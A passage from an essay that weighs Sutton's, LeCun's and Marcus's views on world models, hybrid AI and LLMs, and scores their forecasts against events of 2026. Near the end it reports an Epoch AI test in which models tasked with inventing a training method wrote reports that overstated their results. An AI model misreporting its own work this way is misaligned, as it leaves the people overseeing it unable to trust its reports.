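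AMI Labs is building world models too, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), and Meta has carried on with JEPA without LeCun. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of robot video. Much as with LLMs, its prediction error fell with computing power along a curve that they could extrapolate from smaller models. From one picture, and without the second level of planning, it grasped objects in 67% of trials and lifted them in 50%, but moved them to the right place in only 27%, and clearing a table would take perhaps thirty such moves in a sensible order.

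### Marcus: networks joined to symbols

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus called for a hybrid of neural networks and operations on symbols. He also wanted a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), a way to reason over that knowledge, and a running record of the things in the current situation. He would build some of this in from the start, including basic frameworks for space, time and causality.

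In a robot of this kind, a neural network would recognise the objects on the table and pass symbols to a reasoning system, indicating that cup 1 contains coffee and that Ann is sitting in front of it. The system would also hold general rules, for example that liquid spills when its container tips and that people who are still drinking want to keep their cups. A planner could use these facts and rules to work out that the robot should take the plates and leave cup 1 alone. The rules would cover a style of cup new to the robot, provided the network recognised it as a cup. One weakness of the design is that a correct rule applied to a wrong label gives a wrong action. Someone also has to supply the rules or find a way for the machine to learn them.

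Marcus's paper sets out an agenda but doesn't specify a system to build. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Nature in 2024, is a working hybrid of the kind he has in mind. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine that holds the rules of geometry. In one of their examples, the task is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*.

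1. The engine derives everything it can from the premises. It does not reach the conclusion.
2. The language model proposes a new point: *D*, the midpoint of *BC*.
3. The engine tries again. Now *AB* = *AC*, *BD* = *DC*, and *AD* belongs to both of the smaller triangles, so those triangles have equal sides and therefore equal angles. That completes the proof.

On harder problems, the two parts alternate until the engine finds a proof or time runs out. A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the engine makes every deduction. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past olympiads, while the engine without the language model solved 14. The language model had learned from 100 million artificial proofs and none written by people.

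So the hybrid clearly beats its symbolic half alone. But geometry suits this division of labour unusually well because its rules are few, exact and known in advance, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for everyday situations such as a dinner table.

### Reward, built-in knowledge and video

Reward is central for Sutton and LeCun wants as little reinforcement learning as possible, but their designs are closer than that sounds. LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, includes a fixed cost that the agent tries to keep low and a critic that learns to predict future cost, which are nearly a reward and a value function with the signs reversed. Sutton told Patel that the transition model learns from all of the agent's sensations, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model.

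What they really disagree about is how the agent comes to act well. Sutton's agent improves its policy by trial and error, and LeCun's works out each action from its model. Some of the engineers using JEPA have dropped LeCun's half of this. The La-JEPA controller predicts future encodings only during training, and afterwards outputs its movements directly, without planning. It did about as well as π0.5 on four real-robot tasks. (It learned from demonstrations, which Sutton wouldn't count as experience either.)

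The dispute over built-in knowledge is mainly between Sutton and Marcus. *The Bitter Lesson* draws on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where expert knowledge helped for a while before search or learning on faster computers overtook it. Marcus had already countered this line of thought in 2018, pointing out that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, started with the rules of the game and a method of tree search. Sutton's position is milder than his reputation. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and have been enemies only in practice, and he told Patel that the lesson describes seventy years of history and needn't hold for the next seventy.

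Building structure into a network is different from building in facts. The convolutional network that passed Marcus's copying test had the right structure built in, but no facts about binary numbers. Similarly, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises a JEPA's predictions around objects, where V-JEPA 2.1 uses patches of the image. On a set of robot-arm tasks it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. A better predictor alone raised the older system to 58.3%, so the objects probably account for about half of the gain. Marcus can fairly claim this as support. Sutton could answer that a larger network would learn to identify objects by itself and divide the scene better. His lesson concerns the long run, so one year's results can't refute it.

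LeCun and Sutton also differ over how much a system can learn about the world by watching. LeCun thinks it can learn most of what it needs. Sutton told Patel that infants learn by waving their hands about and seeing what happens. V-JEPA 2's results favour LeCun, because it had more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for each hour of robot data and worked in two labs it had never seen. But it did need the robot data, since ordinary video doesn't show what a given motor command will do. Even that data came from human operators, not from the robot's own attempts. LeCun has since moved a little in Sutton's direction. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that adjusts while planning if, for example, an object weighs less than expected.

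### Has anyone learned a model and then planned with it?

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that the field had "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model." He made exceptions for games like Go and for mathematics, where the program already knows the rules, and he half-expected a counterexample.

Several existing systems plan with a learned model of the world. The best known is DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in Nature in 2020. MuZero learns to turn the current position into a hidden state, and to predict the next hidden state, the reward and the value that follow each possible move. It uses these predictions to search through possible moves. It matched AlphaZero at chess and Go without being given the rules to use in its search, and it also learned 57 Atari games. V-JEPA 2 plans in a similar way with a real robot arm. In their paper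 on V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues cite 1981 work by Sutton and Andrew Barto as an early example of a learned world model.

Javed at once narrowed the claim to "self-discovered abstractions". He said some people learn a model of the next second or millisecond, but his and Sutton's models are more abstract. This version is much harder to refute, because V-JEPA 2 predicts a quarter of a second at a time and MuZero one move at a time. MuZero does learn its own description of the state, but it doesn't represent longer actions such as castling to safety.

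The macro-actions in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* come closer. The network learns them from data, and they worked better than summaries designed by hand. However, the researchers chose the number of levels and trained on segments of up to four seconds, and the robot forms no new macro-actions after training. So Sutton's remark is false as he put it. Javed's version still holds if the agent must keep inventing abstractions for itself, but Oak Lab hasn't shown an agent that does this either.

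### Could an LLM be the starting point?

Patel accepted that most future computing power will go into learning from experience, but he asked why that learning shouldn't start from an LLM. A system that learns from reward has to succeed occasionally, or it has nothing to learn from. A program that types at random will almost never produce a proof, but an LLM that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets some reward that training can build on.

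Sutton rejected Patel's suggestion because he expects people to get locked into human knowledge. He thinks it would be better to copy agents that have already learned from experience, so that new ones don't have to start from nothing. This doesn't really answer Patel, since the first such agent would have no earlier agent to copy.

Some evidence from robotics supports Patel. π0.5 was built from a model trained on images and text, and it nearly matched the best JEPA planner with the cup, though not with the box, as the table shows. In Zholus and colleagues' tests, it beat their largest model at moving objects to the right place, by 53% to 27%, but never lifted one when told to. *World Action Planner* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model trained on images and text proposes the robot's actions, and a learned world model predicts the results. The world model adapted to a real robot after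 only ten attempts, all of which failed.

By 2026 Javed's position was softer than Sutton's had been. He told Sequoia Capital that "we can do as much pre-training as we want", and that his one big disagreement with the LLM companies is that their models stop learning once people start using them. He thinks Oak Lab's algorithms could let a language model go on learning without forgetting. That would require training a new foundation model from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else.

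## How have their forecasts fared?

Sutton, LeCun and Marcus have all made forecasts about LLMs, though some are hard to score. The table shows where the main forecasts stood at the start of December 2026.

| Who | Forecast | Made | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | January 2022 | Failed |
| LeCun | The LLM paradigm has "three to five years" left | January 2025 | Open until January 2030 |
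| Marcus | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | March 2022 | Failed for deep learning, partly right about scaling alone |
| Marcus | What if generative AI "turned out to be a dud"? | August 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Marcus | AI will do fewer than eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Open |
| Marcus | "Expect a major correction, possibly soon" | February 2025 | Partly met, 21 months later |
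| Marcus | No single system will do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Met |
| Marcus | Home robots in 2026 will be "all demo and very little product" | 2025 | Probably right |
| Sutton | LLMs will not represent "the leading edge of AI for more than a decade" | 2025 | Open until about 2035 |
| Sutton | Systems that learn from experience will overtake those built on human text | September 2025 | No date |
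| Sutton | Synthetic data is "a big mistake" | 2026 | No date |

### LeCun on tables and cars

LeCun made his 2022 forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you push a table, he said, the things on it obviously move too, and he believed that no text in the world explains this. ChatGPT came out ten months later, and chatbots were soon answering questions of this kind correctly. One could object that the interview itself had put the answer into text. But the models also cope with other objects on other surfaces, which they could hardly have copied from one transcript. Text evidently carries a good deal of physics that nobody set out to write down. (Knowing what happens to the cup is still different from being able to push the table, so LeCun's argument about controlling a body survives.)

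LeCun said at Davos that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs, at least as the central component of an AI system. Almost two years later, LLMs are still the central component of the leading companies' products. The forecast could become hard to score if those companies combine LLMs with world models, since people would then argue about which part was central.

IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald story, reports that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that there were still no Level 5 cars and no robots that could do a job without training for it. By contrast, he said, any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's driverless cars are Level 4, because they work only in areas and conditions that the company has approved.

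LeCun is right about Level 5, but Waymo's record makes this less impressive than it sounds. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. The article also reports that California barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

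A teenager would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Both LeCun and Marcus warn about this kind of gap, but a system can have such gaps and still be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets. LeCun's comparison does show that people learn to drive from far less practice, and a good safety record doesn't change that. But this point applies to AI in general, and is only weak evidence about whether the solution must avoid LLMs.

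### Marcus on walls and markets

Marcus defended his most famous forecast in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). He quoted two paragraphs as central to his 2022 essay. In them he had written that predicting words in a sentence does not measure comprehension, and that scaling laws (the observed patterns in how models improve with more data and computing power) might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. LeCun, then at Meta, had mocked the essay by replying that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

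Marcus has a case on scaling alone. Companies turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer before they answer, and by late 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was also saying that scaling laws were not physical laws. But those later methods are deep learning too, and deep learning has plainly not hit a wall. Marcus wrote in the same article that longer reasoning was "probably not enough to rescue the rickety enterprise of generative AI", but in technical terms it has achieved much more than he expected.

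His financial warning is harder to judge, because "might be a dud" is compatible with almost any outcome. He later predicted more specifically that OpenAI would lose its lead, that no company would have much protection from competitors, and that price wars would make it hard to profit. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says this has happened. OpenAI did lose its clear lead, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second to Anthropic's. Marcus also writes that no leading AI company has been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes partly to subsidies, and that one family of Claude models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.

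When he wrote this on 13 November, Nvidia's shares had lost 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. He called it a bubble popping, but admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Some of the fall was due to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that President Trump soon intervened to have Huang reinstated.

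Marcus also predicted that Anthropic, which had hoped to go public at $2 trillion, would be lucky to do so at $1.5 trillion. Six days later it sold shares at a price that valued it at almost exactly $1.5 trillion, in what the Associated Press (2026) called *the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below that price within a week, but by 4 December, Fortune reported, they were about 45% above it, valuing the company at roughly $2.2 trillion. It was therefore no dud for anyone who bought at the offer price. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and only several years of accounts can settle Marcus's argument, which is about what the companies will earn.

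### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's clearest commitment is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is about 91%. (The two men say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and imply no doubt on Marcus's side.)

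A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

In September 2026, in his response to GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was already debatable. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor scored Marcus's forecast for 2025 as correct, but thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of that year.

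| Task, shortened | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | Plausible, but needs a test |
| Do the same for a new novel | Plausible; Taylor thought it perhaps met in 2025 |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close for the turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3, open for the rest |
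| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Plausible, since software can look up every citation |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open; "reliably" and "bug-free" are the obstacles |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Disputed |
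| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably met |

The last task has changed most since Marcus wrote. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, had objected to its original wording, so a footnote narrows it to 20 papers, all of which the AI has to get right. The papers come from different fields, and their proofs rely on results that are already in formal libraries or within a few pages' reading of them.

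Two projects were far harder than that. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a similar team that took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages.

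Neither project is strictly the test, because the companies chose their own theorems. In the test, the AI would fail if it got even one of the 20 papers wrong. Some published proofs also contain mistakes, as Axiom's agents found in the classification. A checker will reject a faithful conversion of a mistaken proof, so the AI would have to repair it. But agents that can work through 15,000 pages and find the errors should manage 20 ordinary papers, and the judges don't need to wait for someone to run the test.

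Brundage needs to win eight of the ten tasks, so three failures would lose him the bet. The most likely failures are the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Mowshowitz, who is usually quick to credit AI with new abilities, wrote in late November that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage has to win every other task, including the discoveries.

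Some would say AI systems have already made the discoveries. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) states that they "are autonomously resolving major open questions". The task also requires the discoveries to be "paradigm-shifting", and judges could reasonably doubt whether a proof that few people understand has shifted a paradigm yet. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. He probably remains the favourite, mainly because of the prize-winning prose that the bet also calls for.

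Marcus might have done worse with an earlier version of his bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered to bet against Musk's claim that human-level AI would arrive by 2029. AI would have had to manage three of five tasks, which involved films, novels, code, formalised proofs, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Formalising proofs looks done and reading novels looks close, but Musk never replied to the offer.

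### Sutton's forecasts and what would test them

Only one of Sutton's forecasts has anything like a date. Taylor lists Sutton's remark about the leading edge under 2035, presumably taking it to mean that something else will have replaced LLMs by then. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs have "had a good run" and "might be at risk" once agents can learn continually and plan with their own abstractions, but didn't say when.

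Sutton also described LLMs as both a positive and a negative example of *The Bitter Lesson*, because they make use of vastly more computing power but are eventually limited by what people have written down. This implies that agents learning from experience will overtake them. That prediction would gain strong support if an agent that started with little or no human text learned a job while doing it and beat the best LLM-based agent given similar computing power. It would lose support if, after years of well-funded attempts, the best continual learners were still LLMs whose makers had found a way to keep updating the weights. Companies already train LLMs on the outcomes of the models' actions. If that training grows until the text hardly matters, the result will be ambiguous, and both sides will say they were right.

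Synthetic data is training data that a program or another model generates. Sutton objects that any program people write will produce a small, inaccurate world. Javed added that people have to decide which artificial data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. For example, somebody would have to understand echolocation to generate the right data for a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expert.

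One of the hosts objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them each time they failed to match the road. He thinks agents should learn in simulators too, but in ones they build themselves from experience. That is much milder than "a big mistake", a description that doesn't fit AlphaGeometry, which learned olympiad geometry entirely from artificial proofs. The claim is still unsettled outside closed domains such as geometry. A robot that trained mainly in simulators built by people, and then worked in unfamiliar homes without further learning, would be strong evidence against Sutton. His view would gain support if systems trained in simulation kept meeting surprises that they could handle only by learning on the job.

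### The proofs of 2026

None of the forecasts in the first table hints at what happened in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the main events. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and in October it released hundreds more results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

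Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof ought to give people insight and that this one gives none. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and does not affect the question of what AI can do.

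Sutton can account for these results because he had already told Sequoia Capital that mathematics, where the rules are known in advance, was an exception. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a fuller version of his argument, in which discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and pure generative AI lacks evaluation. In his view, checking that a proof is formally valid or that a program runs successfully provides that evaluation. Sutton named AlphaProof and Claude Code among the systems already capable of true discovery.

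He made this exemption after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad but before the autumn's proofs. The amount of human knowledge that went into the result fits his view less well. Claude learned from human text, and the proof drew on mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Sutton expects systems like this to lose in the long run, though they are winning in mathematics for now.

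LeCun says LLMs do well at tasks made of discrete symbols. IT之家 reports that he said in Seoul that they excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much less predictable. He has long made the point about prediction, but in 2024 he still counted mathematics among the models' weaknesses and made an exception for it only later. His explanation is also the weakest of those offered, because mathematics can be very hard to predict. Nobody had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years, for example. Discrete symbols help mostly because they allow exact checking, which is closer to what Sutton and Marcus say.

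Marcus exempted mathematics and coding from his doubts early. He wrote in February 2025 that demonstrations of longer reasoning all used these two domains, where companies can generate "massive amounts of verified data", and that this was "fine for those domains" but unlikely to carry over to the open-ended world. This was a good call, but two of the tasks in his bet, formalising proofs and writing correct code, fall in the domains he exempted. Weeks earlier, he had agreed that success at eight tasks on the bet's list would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If he now treats those two as easy cases, the list is less demanding than it looked.

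Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that the two had relied on Lean, which he called a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system".

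Some of Marcus's details were soon out of date. He cited a length of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge then admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. Mowshowitz reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus's point about guidance still holds for this proof, though Litt had already described other systems as working autonomously.

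Critics charge that Marcus has relabelled formal verification as symbolic AI so that he can share the credit. They point out that Lean checks a proof, while the hard part is finding one, which a neural network did. Marcus replies that the solution depended heavily on Lean and mathlib, and that he said in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Both sides are partly right. A model that can test each step and build on the ones that pass can keep a very long argument sound, which it couldn't do by judging its own text. So this was a hybrid success, and Marcus was arguing for hybrids when few others were. But Lean contains no theory of space, time or causality, and the ideas came from the network. Sutton can claim the same success, about as fairly, as an example of search guided by a clear goal.

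A test by the research group Epoch AI complicates the view that checking is what matters, which implies that AI should do well wherever a machine can score the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could test their ideas by running experiments, and spent thousands of dollars doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

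These results favour the critics, since a model that could do what a good researcher does should have come closer. They fit the exemption for checkable domains less well, because a training method can be checked too. The difference may be that Lean reports exactly which step of a proof fails, whereas a training experiment costs money and returns only a noisy number.
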